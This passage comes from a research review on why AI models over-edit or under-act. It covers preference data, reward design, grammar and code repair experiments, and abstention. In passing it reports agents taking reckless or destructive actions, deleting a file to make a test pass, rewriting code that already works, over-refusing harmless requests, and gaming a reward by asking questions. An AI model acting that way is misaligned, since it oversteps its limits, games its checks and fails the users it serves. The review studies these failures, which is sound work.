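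The right response to an impossible task is to stop and report it, so this tests abstention. The drop from 48% to zero suggests that developers can change the behaviour quickly, at least in situations they know about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Anthropic calls actions "reckless" when they ignore stated or commonsense safety limits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside digest of an Anthropic system card, presents such actions as the main alignment concern about Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the model as the best-aligned that Anthropic had released, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

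In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, teaching a model to spot forbidden actions won't be enough to prevent them.

These reports don't show that agents prefer acting to doing nothing. An agent that deletes a file to make a test pass is pursuing a goal in a bad way, and it might have left the file alone if there had been an easier way. That explanation doesn't fit an agent that edits working code after a false bug report, since the goal was already met.

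### Evidence that models prefer to do nothing

Language models often lean towards inaction in moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with human participants. Some questions pitted self-interest against helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

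*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each asked in two ways. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether the driver should tell them to proceed. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver should stop them. Someone who favours ending the deer's suffering would answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times means preferring inaction whatever the outcome, and answering "yes" both times means preferring action.

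| Model | "No" both times (inaction) | "Yes" both times (action) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Inaction was the more common bias in seven of the eight models tested, all but Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models showed less inaction bias than smaller ones from the same family. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed, so the rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. The average inaction rate across the eight models was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full set.

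Prompting a model to state a moral principle before answering usually made its answers more consistent. On average, it also lowered the rate of inaction but raised the rate of answering "yes" both times.

In this test, "no" always means leaving things alone, so a habit of answering "no" would look the same as a preference for inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a habit, with models leaning towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the wording, the order of the options and the answer labels separately across 20 dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, meaning it leaned away from "yes". Of that, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. Huang found no clear tendency to reject the proposals themselves.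 GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had almost no bias towards either word but a clear tendency to approve the proposals (+0.42).

Some of the apparent omission bias may therefore be a bias in choosing between the words "yes" and "no", particularly in older models. That bias would still matter to someone who asked a chatbot a yes-or-no question about surgery. It is less informative about an agent with tools, which rarely has to answer "yes" or "no".

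The preference for inaction seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. PsyPost reports that Cheung and colleagues found it in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version trained only to predict text. Later training can evidently push a model towards doing nothing as well as doing too much.

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, is a familiar example. Liu and colleagues cite the benchmarks OR-Bench and XSTest as evidence that safety training causes it. A model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the word sounds violent. The same model could still cancel a flight too early, because a request to rebook a seat doesn't sound dangerous.

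These results count against a general preference for action. Bar-Eli and colleagues' explanation for goalkeepers may fit better, because it depends on what people expect in a given situation. A user who gives an agent a task expects it to do something, while a person who describes a moral dilemma may expect caution. A model that learned both expectations could act too often as an agent and recommend action too rarely as an adviser. None of these studies tested that idea by giving one model the same decision both as an agent's task and as a moral dilemma.

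## Is the preference data to blame, or something else?

To show that one-sided edit data causes over-editing, a researcher would train two copies of the same model on the same number of preference pairs. The unchanged input would lose in every pair for the first copy but win in some pairs for the second. The researcher would then test both copies on inputs that need repair and inputs that don't, because a model that had stopped editing altogether would look perfect if tested only on inputs that need no changes.

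No one appears to have published exactly that comparison. The grammar experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest, but always rejecting the unchanged sentence also made the chosen and rejected sentences in each pair more similar.

Two newer projects use or propose such pairs, but neither tests whether a model trained on them leaves sound inputs alone. *Macro* (2026) trains a model to write counterfactual explanations, which are lightly altered texts that make a classifier change its verdict. If the model copies the input exactly, the copy becomes the rejected output, to discourage copying. A copy is always wrong in that task, so the developers had no reason to check whether the model could still leave a text alone. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a DPO loss in which the model's original passage is always rejected in favor of an editor's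 replacement. It leaves the comparison with imitation training to future work.

Most of the experiments that vary the share of no-change examples use imitation training rather than preference training. This is a milder test, because imitation training makes the target text more likely but doesn't directly penalize an unchanged copy of the input, whereas DPO does when that copy is the rejected output.

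### Grammar training with and without untouched sentences

Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to imitate human corrections on three versions of the same data. The first had only sentences with errors. The second also kept the sentences that the human correctors had left alone. The third and largest also added every corrected sentence as an input that should stay the same. The table gives results on the BEA-2019 development set, and its last column is calculated from precision and recall.

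| Training sentences that need no edit | Precision | Recall | Wrong edits per 100 needed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 58.8% | 38 |
| About 33% | 69.0% | 57.1% | 26 |
| About 60% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 21 |

Keeping the untouched sentences removed about a third of the wrong edits and lost fewer than two right ones per 100 needed. This suggests that the model learned something about when to edit, since a model that simply edited less everywhere would probably have lost more of the right edits. The extra copies worked less well, losing about one right edit for every wrong one avoided.

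The three versions also differ in size, from about 42,000 sentences to 105,000, so the models didn't get equal amounts of training. Another experiment by Staruch and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained the model on the same sentences each time, flawed ones first and correct ones last, and varied only the learning rate (the size of each training step) in the last stage. With the smallest steps, the model made 58 right edits and 30 wrong ones per 100 needed. With steps five times as large, it made 25 right and 6 wrong. So stronger training on copies does make a model edit less, and too much of it makes the model leave most errors uncorrected.

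Before large language models, developers often removed unchanged sentences from their training data. Their correctors, trained from scratch, missed too many errors, so training only on sentences with errors was a sensible remedy. The same kind of data can harm a model that already edits too much.

Much of the gain in one of those older systems probably came from better-matched, higher-quality data, though it is sometimes taken as evidence for adding correct sentences late in training. In *GECToR*, Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) describe a corrector from the writing-software company Grammarly that labels each word with an action, such as keep, delete or replace. They trained it on artificial errors, then on real sentences with errors, and finally on a smaller set in which about a third of the sentences were correct. In the final stage, precision on the BEA-2019 development set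 rose from 46.4% to 52.6%, and recall rose from 37.9% to 43.0%. More practice at leaving text alone should not raise recall, but the final set was also of higher quality and came from the same collection as the development set, which could raise both.

A later adjustment to the same system is more informative. Omelianchuk and colleagues added a fixed amount to the probability of "keep" and had the system leave a sentence alone if its probability of error was below a set minimum. Precision rose to 66.0% and recall fell to 33.8%. The adjustment is the bonus for editing with its sign reversed, applied after training, and it moved precision and recall in the directions the earlier calculation predicts.

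### Answers that were already right

A model that reviews its own work must also choose whether to change anything, since its first answer may need no correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. Without further training, the model changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time, so it made about three in ten of its correct answers wrong.

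They then trained the model by imitation in two ways. STaR used the model's own successful revisions, in which a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. For each method, they also trained a version with added examples in which both answers were right.

| Training | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 15.8% |
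| STaR, repairs only | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right answers added | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT, repairs only | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers added | 0% | 0% |

The STaR results are what we would expect if one-sided data were to blame. Training only on repairs made the model change slightly more right answers to wrong ones, and adding examples that began with a right answer nearly stopped it from doing this.

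Pair-SFT is the best counterexample in this literature. Its training data contained only repairs, with no examples of a right answer left alone, yet the model turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones than it had before training. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models changed their answers between attempts and found that the trained models often changed nothing. The HelpSteer3 team had a similar problem when imitation training on human edits produced a model that copied its input. One-sided data evidently doesn't cause over-editing under every training method, and imitation can even make a model edit too little. DPO is less likely to have this effect when the unchanged copy is the rejected output.

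The experiment counts a change as harmful only if it makes a correct final answer wrong, so a pointless rewrite that reaches the same answer goes unrecorded.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite weakness, because its tests can reward a needless rewrite. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to revise larger models' answers. It first learned to copy answers, in a warm-up that used between 2% and 50% of the data, and then to correct them. The warm-up improved the final scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Ji and colleagues didn't report how often the model changed answers that were already good. The copying stage also doesn't appear to select good answers, so it teaches the model how to copy but not when to. The data came from preference collections, but the model was trained by imitation. The data also wasn't fully one-sided, because the correction set kept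 any original answer that already met the project's principles.

Training data can also fix a model that corrects too little. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents a "blind spot" in which language models fail to correct errors in their own output. Training on examples that contain an error followed by its correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. The effect appeared on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the sampled training examples were about other subjects. A habit of correcting can thus spread to subjects that are rare in the training data, which makes it more plausible that such a habit could spread from flawed inputs to sound ones. But the study used imitation training and real errors, so it doesn't show that the trained models also began to "correct" things that were right.

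### Requests that no tool fits

Developers of tool-using models have run cleaner experiments on the share of no-action examples. These models receive a request and a list of functions they can call, such as a weather lookup, and should make no call if none fits.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, noticed that training on data for choosing functions made a model better at calling them but worse at recognizing when none was suitable. They created no-action examples by removing the correct function from the list and making an empty list the right answer. Then they trained Qwen2-1.5B on 10,000 examples at a time, varying only the share of no-action examples. As that share rose, the model got better at recognizing unsuitable functions and worse at making calls. Overall performance was best at about 10%, though they warn that the figure may differ for other models and data.

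The total amount of training stayed fixed, so it can't explain this result. But the result is about imitation, and choosing not to call a function is simpler than judging that a paragraph is finished.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) went on to use preference pairs. In their data, the right response may be a tool call, a question about missing details, or an admission that the available tools can't help. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model did on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

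| Training | Correct when no tool fits | Correct when a call is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public tool-calling data | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| The same, with *When2Call* examples to imitate | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| Public data, then *When2Call* preference pairs | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Training on the preference pairs more than doubled the model's accuracy when no tool fitted, without making it worse at calling tools. A smaller 4-billion-parameter model also became more accurate when no tool fitted, rising from 41.1% to 77.4%, but its accuracy when a call was needed fell by about four points.

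This is good evidence that preference data can change whether a model acts. It doesn't show that one-sided pairs caused the original problem, because the baseline model had learned by imitation and Ross and colleagues never trained a version on pairs in which the tool call always won. The preference-trained model had also seen more examples in total, since its preference stage came on top of the baseline training.

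### What else could make a model edit?

Staruch and colleagues attribute over-editing to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and to the freedom of expression that instruction training adds. If they are right, models should over-edit before they see any preference pairs, and their edits should replace unusual wording with common wording. The studies of prose fit this explanation well, since models from different companies changed people's writing in much the same direction.

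If models over-edit because they favour fluent text, their needless edits should also vary, since there are many fluent ways to reword a sentence but few ways to fix a missing article. The voting method of Goto and colleagues relies on this variation, but some unnecessary edits survived even a unanimous vote, and these look more like a consistent tendency than a random choice of phrasing. Voting did not improve a model trained with Liang's edit-wise preference method, and Goto and colleagues suggest this is because the training had already dealt with over-correction. If so, suitable preference data can counteract over-correction even if preference data didn't cause it.

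Fluency explains much less about agents, because a coding agent that receives a report of an already-fixed bug and repairs a different problem isn't smoothing out awkward phrasing. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest the cause is "task-level sycophancy", meaning that the agent accepts the report's premise that something is wrong without checking it. If so, needless edits should become much rarer when the request allows for the possibility that nothing is wrong, and in FixedBench, adding one instruction to that effect did make them much rarer.

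The large effect of a single instruction shows that task framing matters and that the model can refrain from editing, but not why it so readily accepts the premise that something needs correcting. In one-sided data, every request for a correction comes with something to correct, so a model could learn to trust the request. A prompt could then override what it had learned. The training bias may therefore take the form of obedience to the premise, and prompting experiments alone can't separate the two.

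Wording doesn't always have the same effect, either. In the self-correction experiments, untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash spoiled 15.8% of answers with the standard instruction but only 4.2% with Self-Refine, a different prompting procedure. On programming problems with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Self-Refine spoiled more answers than the standard instruction, 11.0% compared with 4.9%. Permission to do nothing isn't always enough to prevent needless edits. In DoGBench, GPT-5.5 had that permission and still made documentation updates that weren't needed.

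Some over-editing looks more like an effort to be thorough. If training rewards answers that are long or seem complete, models should mostly add things. That fits Python repairs, where the most common kind of over-edit was adding input checks and fallbacks. It may also fit FixedBench, where Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone and 41.4% of those in which it edited the code needlessly. Gloaguen and colleagues interpret this as action bias diverted into checking, but writing a test is also a reasonable way to find out whether a bug is gone. A reward for thoroughness doesn't explain why a grammar corrector swaps one correct word for another of the same length. If that reward comes from human or model judges who prefer fuller answers, it is also a problem with preference data, though a different one from always rejecting the original.

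The remaining possible cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that all require a change, which Gloaguen and colleagues propose for coding agents but don't test. SWE-bench's task selection shows why this is plausible. It keeps only code changes for which at least one test fails beforehand and passes afterwards, so an empty patch can never succeed. If developers train agents on tasks selected in the same way, doing nothing always earns the lowest reward, which makes the training data one-sided even without preference pairs.

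Two results fit this account. Zhu and colleagues' model made much larger edits when it was rewarded only for passing tests than when the reward also penalized excessive edits. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts at a problem soon learned to keep its first answer, the opposite of action bias. In their set-up, repeating a correct answer earned full reward. Reinforcement learning therefore has no built-in preference for action, and what a model learns from it depends on whether leaving things alone is ever rewarded. Neither result shows what happened in the training of commercial agents.

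### Models that turn edits down

If models had a universal bias toward editing, they should accept almost any proposed change, especially a good one. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Four mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program picked out 85 drafts that broke a rule and, for each, an edit that fixed the problem without breaking another rule.

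The models rejected 15.3% of these verified fixes to their own drafts. Models that hadn't written the drafts rejected 20.4%, a difference within the margin of error. So the models showed no measurable preference for their own text.

The models' reasons make the rejections look sensible. A language model classified the reasons and found that in 38 of the 39 cases in which a model rejected a fix to its own draft, it pointed to a flaw in the fix. In one case, the fix added a required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. The checking program tested only the formal rules, so some of the "good" fixes may have made the text worse.

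The main test included no needless edits, so it can't show whether the models would have rejected them too. An early pilot came closer by offering two models several near-duplicate fixes for the same draft. The models accepted only about 44% of the fixes. In roughly half of the rejections, they said the edit was redundant because another one already fixed the problem. The pilot covered only 35 fixes to 11 drafts, but it suggests that even fairly weak models can recognize a pointless edit when someone asks them to judge it.

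Judging someone else's edit is a different task from revising a text, though. A model that rejects an edit has still done what it was asked to do, but a model asked to revise may treat leaving the text unchanged as a failure. The same model could therefore make a synonym swap when revising that it would reject when judging.

The tool-calling results also suggest that models don't all share a bias toward acting. Ross and colleagues expected models to call tools too often because their training data rarely showed them doing anything else, but only the Llama models consistently did. The Qwen and xLAM models were often right not to call a tool but then made a different mistake, such as asking for more information when they should have said that they couldn't help.

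### How strong is the causal case?

The case that preference data causes over-editing is fairly strong for editing models trained on pairs in which the unchanged input always loses. The loss function rewards any departure from the input, and the one experiment that trained a model on such pairs produced severe over-correction. Imitation-learning experiments in grammar and tool use show that adding no-change examples reduces unwanted action, and two of them rule out the amount of data as the explanation.

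The size of the effect is less certain. Removing the untouched sentences from imitation training lowered Gemma 2's precision by about 8 points, while always rejecting the source in preference training lowered the precision of Liang's model by about 40. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that penalizing the copy does more harm than leaving out examples of good copies. The Pair-SFT result is another reason not to assume that every model trained only on repairs will over-edit.

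The case for blaming preference data is much weaker for general assistants such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. Their developers haven't published the data, so outsiders can't tell how often an unchanged input wins. Even a published recipe may not answer the question if the original answer isn't in the prompt, as with Meta's Llama 3.

Assistants also differ in how much they over-edit. On the same Python bugs, GPT-5.5 added about four times as much unneeded code as Claude Opus 4.7. Pretraining on broadly similar public text probably can't explain such a gap, which suggests that later training does. But later training includes imitation, preference pairs, reinforcement learning and rewards for particular styles, and any of these could produce the gap. One-sided preference pairs plausibly contribute to over-editing in these assistants, but no published evidence implicates them specifically.

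## How can training and deployment let "no change" win?

An editor that can't be certain whether an input is flawed has to weigh two risks. Let G be the gain from editing a flawed input and H the harm from editing a sound one, and count leaving the input alone as zero. If p is the probability that the input is flawed, an edit is worth p·G − (1 − p)·H on average, which is positive only when

p > H / (G + H).

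Suppose a needed edit gains 1 point and a needless one loses 3, perhaps because somebody has to find the change and undo it. The model should then edit only if it is more than 75% sure that something is wrong. This assumes that the edit works. If only half of the repairs succeed and failed ones do no harm, the expected gain G drops to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 86%.

Suppose the model gets 100 inputs, of which 10 are flawed. A model trained only on flawed inputs may treat every input as flawed and edit all 100, which would score 10 − 270 = −260. Returning everything unchanged would score 0. Even a model with fairly good judgement can score below that. If it edits 90% of the flawed inputs and only 5% of the sound ones, it makes 9 needed edits and 4.5 needless ones, for a score of −4.5. At the same 90% rate, it would beat returning everything unchanged only if it edited fewer than about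 3.3% of the sound inputs.

A model's confidence also depends on the mix of flawed and sound inputs it trained on. Suppose half of the training inputs were flawed, and the model rates a new input 90% likely to be flawed. That is odds of 9 to 1, which is right only if flawed and sound inputs are equally common. If only one deployed input in ten is flawed, the true odds are 1 to 1. For the true probability to reach 75%, the model's estimate would have to be above 96%. This correction is impossible for a model that rates every input 100% likely to be flawed, because its estimates contain no information about which inputs are sound.

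The code editor Cursor builds such a threshold into training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so making a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The threshold can be this low because a user can ignore a bad suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

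### Building pairs in which the copy wins

The needless edit in a no-change pair should be one a model might plausibly make, because an absurd edit is easy to reject and would teach little about synonym swaps. The model being trained is probably the best source of such edits. A developer can give it text that needs no correction, ask for corrections, and use any edited version as the rejected output.

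Preferring the unchanged copy risks rejecting real improvements, which judges found among GPT-4o's grammar corrections. Someone therefore has to check the edits, and the copy should win whenever the edit is no better. Tests can't make this judgement for code, since a pointless rewrite can pass them all.

Many inputs that need no editing already exist, such as the translations that editors left unchanged in Berger's data and the drafts that the reviewing model approved in Critic-Evol. A model could make a needless edit to each one, giving a pair in which the original is chosen and the edit is rejected. Someone would still need to check a sample of the originals, because a hurried editor can leave an error in place.

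*BOUND* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. It takes a successful run and finds the earliest point at which the agent could give a correct answer supported by its evidence. Answering at that point becomes the chosen output, and searching again becomes the rejected one. Both start from the same question, history and evidence, so they differ only in whether the agent stops. Unsuccessful runs supply corrective pairs, so stopping doesn't win in every pair.

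In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured how including correct programs affects reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.5 models to repair 5,274 buggy programs, rewarding them only for passing the tests. They then asked the models to debug 1,512 correct programs, using a prompt that described the code as buggy. In another version of the training, they added 1,055 correct programs and rewarded the models for passing the tests while changing few lines.

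| Model and training programs | Buggy programs repaired | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, buggy only | 55.1% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, buggy and correct | 50.6% | 73.7% | 7.9% |
| 9B, untrained | 41.2% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, buggy only | 63.9% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, buggy and correct | 61.3% | 71.8% | 7.9% |

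Training on buggy programs alone made both models more likely to edit correct code, and the same happened to a 27-billion-parameter model. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks that always need a change can teach needless editing, at least in fairly small open models. Adding the correct programs more than reversed the effect, but the models then repaired somewhat fewer real bugs.

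Correct programs made up about 17% of that mix, while Hammer's tool-calling models did best with about 10% no-action examples, so neither figure is a general rule. Too many such examples can make a model hold back when it should act. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, reports that fine-tuning on examples of abstention can lead models to decline questions they could answer. Preference training can correct this excess caution, or cause it if the pairs favour abstaining. The survey also cites conflicting results on whether abstention learned in one subject carries over to others, so examples from grammar correction may not help a coding agent.

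A model trained on very few no-change examples can still edit too little. GitHub first trained its model for suggesting edits on pull requests, which contained almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone, yet the model often suggested nothing. One likely reason is that pull requests show finished changes, so the model rarely edited the half-written code that programmers actually work on. After GitHub collected real editing sessions, users complained of too many suggestions instead. GitHub then added more no-edit examples and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion, but it hasn't published the separate effect of each.

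### Learning from single outputs

Many approved texts have no rejected edit to pair with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a training method that doesn't need one. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. Each example is one output with a label, "desirable" or "undesirable". As in DPO, the method measures how much more likely the output has become since the start:

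r = log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. The value of an example is

λ_D · σ( β(r − z) ) if the output is desirable, and λ_U · σ( β(z − r) ) if it is undesirable,

where λ_D and λ_U are weights that the developer sets. Training raises the total value.

In KTO, an approved sentence is a complete training example: the prompt contains the sentence, the output repeats it, and the label is "desirable". DPO can't use this example on its own because it trains on pairs of outputs. KTO applies a logistic function to the difference between the output's reward and a reference point. Both start at zero, where the function is steepest, so training immediately makes the copy more likely.

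KTO did at least as well as DPO in most of the experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, they kept only one output per prompt for KTO, which removed 72% of the training data. A judge model chose the resulting answers over a standard set 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data, a difference within the margin of error. These experiments tested general chatbot quality, mathematics and coding, so they don't show how well KTO trains a model to leave text alone.

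KTO also doesn't remove one-sidedness by itself. If every unchanged copy of the input is labeled "undesirable", KTO penalizes copying just as DPO does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the weighted number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. This balances good outputs against bad ones, but an editing model also needs a balance between copies and edits. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 flawed sentences, each with a good correction and a bad copy, plus 9,000 approved sentences whose copies count as desirable. That gives 10,000 desirable examples and 1,000 undesirable ones, so with λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6.7 and 10. If the model can't tell sound sentences from flawed ones, training initially pushes it towards copying at the low end of that range and towards editing at the high end.

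KTO gives little weight to examples that look very hard, which protects it from mislabeled data. But it could also give little weight to approved copies that other training has already made very unlikely. With β at 0.1, a copy whose r is 50 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the initial gradient weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and longer training when a model underfits in this way.

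### Charging for the size of an edit

A reward can also favour smaller edits directly, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRepair, a method that needs no human-written bugs and whose reward needs no reference repair.

In PRepair, the model first writes 32 faulty versions of the correct solution to each programming task, and four are kept that differ from one another as much as possible. Ke's team then discards any that still pass the task's tests. This produced 10,242 buggy programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. The versions that passed could have served as inputs that need no repair, but PRepair trains only on broken code.

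The model then learns to repair the programs through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training favours those that score above the group's average. A failed repair earns 0. A successful one earns 1, minus a penalty for size if enough of the group succeeded:

reward = 1 − β · σ( (edit cost − group mean) / group standard deviation ).

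The edit cost is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program, and its mean and standard deviation cover only the successful repairs. Here β is the size of the penalty, not DPO's drift setting. The best results came with a β of 0.05 and a penalty that applied when at least 80% of the attempts succeeded. With that β, a successful repair with an average edit cost gets a reward of 0.975, and one with an edit cost one standard deviation higher gets 0.963. This gap is tiny compared with the difference between success and failure, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so when every attempt succeeds, which repairs become more likely depends only on their edit cost.

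Ke and colleagues compared this with a reward for correctness alone. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of programs repaired in one attempt, and the second is the share repaired with an edit no larger than the reference fix.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model and language | Untrained | Correctness reward | Edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% / 33.7% | 80.5% / 34.3% | 79.1% / 68.0% |
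| 7B, Python | 86.3% / 60.7% | 89.8% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% / 34.1% | 47.9% / 18.6% | 52.6% / 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% / 36.7% | 68.4% / 8.5% | 68.7% / 68.1% |

The edit-aware reward kept nearly all of the gain in correctness and made the repairs much smaller. The Python results are more convincing because people planted the bugs in that test. The Verilog test and training programs came from the same collection, and models injected the bugs in both, so the results in the last row may look better than they should.

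Keeping the penalty small seems to have mattered more than applying it only to groups that mostly succeeded. With a β of 0.05 but no minimum success rate, the 7B model did about as well on Python (90.7% and 81.7%). Raising β to 0.25 while keeping the 80% minimum lowered these figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

Ke and colleagues didn't test the model on correct programs, but Zhan and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-4B with the same reward and ran that test. The retrained model left 43.3% of the correct programs unchanged, compared with 19.3% after training for correctness alone, but it broke slightly more of them (18.8% compared with 17.8%). About a third of its needless edits therefore broke a working program, compared with 22% for the other model. The 9B and 27B models showed the same pattern. The reason may be that a model trained to make one small, decisive change will alter a single operator in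 a correct line, which is the same kind of edit used to plant a bug.

PreciseCoder, the method that Zhan's group proposes, is meant to avoid rewarding patches that are small but wrong. Two-thirds of its reward depends on the tests, and the rest depends on which edited lines were needed. A program checks this by combining each edit with the reference fixes for the other bugs and running the tests. With this reward, the 4B model repaired as many bugs as it did with the tests-only reward. It left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged and broke 13.5%, although its training data contained no correct programs. Training only on buggy programs therefore doesn't have to teach over-editing if the reward separates useful lines from useless ones. But every training program needs a reference repair, and adding correct programs to ordinary training worked much better for leaving correct code alone.

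A reward can also make inaction too attractive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this happened with Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. Answering questions takes the user's time, so a reward that ignores that time will produce too many questions.

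### Separating the decision from the edit

A developer can use one component to decide whether to edit and another to make the edits. Karpo and Chernodub cite a grammar corrector by Li and Wang that detects errors before correcting them. With this design, the developer can raise or lower the detector's threshold without retraining the editor. GitHub Copilot once used a simple version for code completion. According to Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, a small statistical model scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The design's weakness is that the editor cannot fix errors the detector misses.

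In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) put one check before a repair agent and another after it. They tested the system on 174 human-reported bugs at Google. Without the checks, a single attempt by the agent succeeded 11% of the time, so a developer reviewing its patches would have rejected almost nine in ten.

The first check uses only the bug report to predict whether the agent will succeed. If the predicted probability is below 50%, the agent doesn't try. The second check runs existing tests on the finished patch. A language model then uses the report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do. A second call to the model judges the patch against that description and gives a confidence score.

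| Checks | Bugs with a patch to show | Success rate of one patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 attempted | 11% |
| Before repair only | 39 | 21% |
| Before and after, any approved patch | 33 | 29% |
| Before and after, top 25% by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Before and after, top 10% by confidence | 12 | 53% |

The checks raised the success rate but also blocked many good repairs. The agent could fix 47 of the bugs if it had 20 attempts at each, but the published percentages imply that only about 17 of those got past the first check. When Cambronero and colleagues gave the second check patches known to work, it accepted 54% on a simple yes-or-no judgement and only 16% at the strictest setting.

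The judge also accepted some bad patches. One report asked for numbers to appear without a decimal point in a particular case. The agent removed the decimal point everywhere, and the patch passed because the model's description of a correct fix didn't mention the restriction. Without such a description, the judge approved nearly everything, including 64% of the faulty patches, compared with 28% of them when it had one. A second model can evidently have its own bias towards accepting changes.

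All 174 bugs were real and needed a code change, so the first check predicts whether the agent can fix a bug, not whether there is anything to fix. A report of a bug that somebody fixed last week could still pass the check by being clear, specific and easy to locate.

In grammar correction, Goto and colleagues filtered edits by voting, and Park and colleagues trained a small model to undo excess edits. Park's team also tried using a large language model to undo them. The prompt marked every change for review and warned against both needless and missing edits, but overall performance fell. A second step that corrects the first step's edits seems to need its own training, or at least better evidence than the first step had.

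### Telling the model that "no change" is a success

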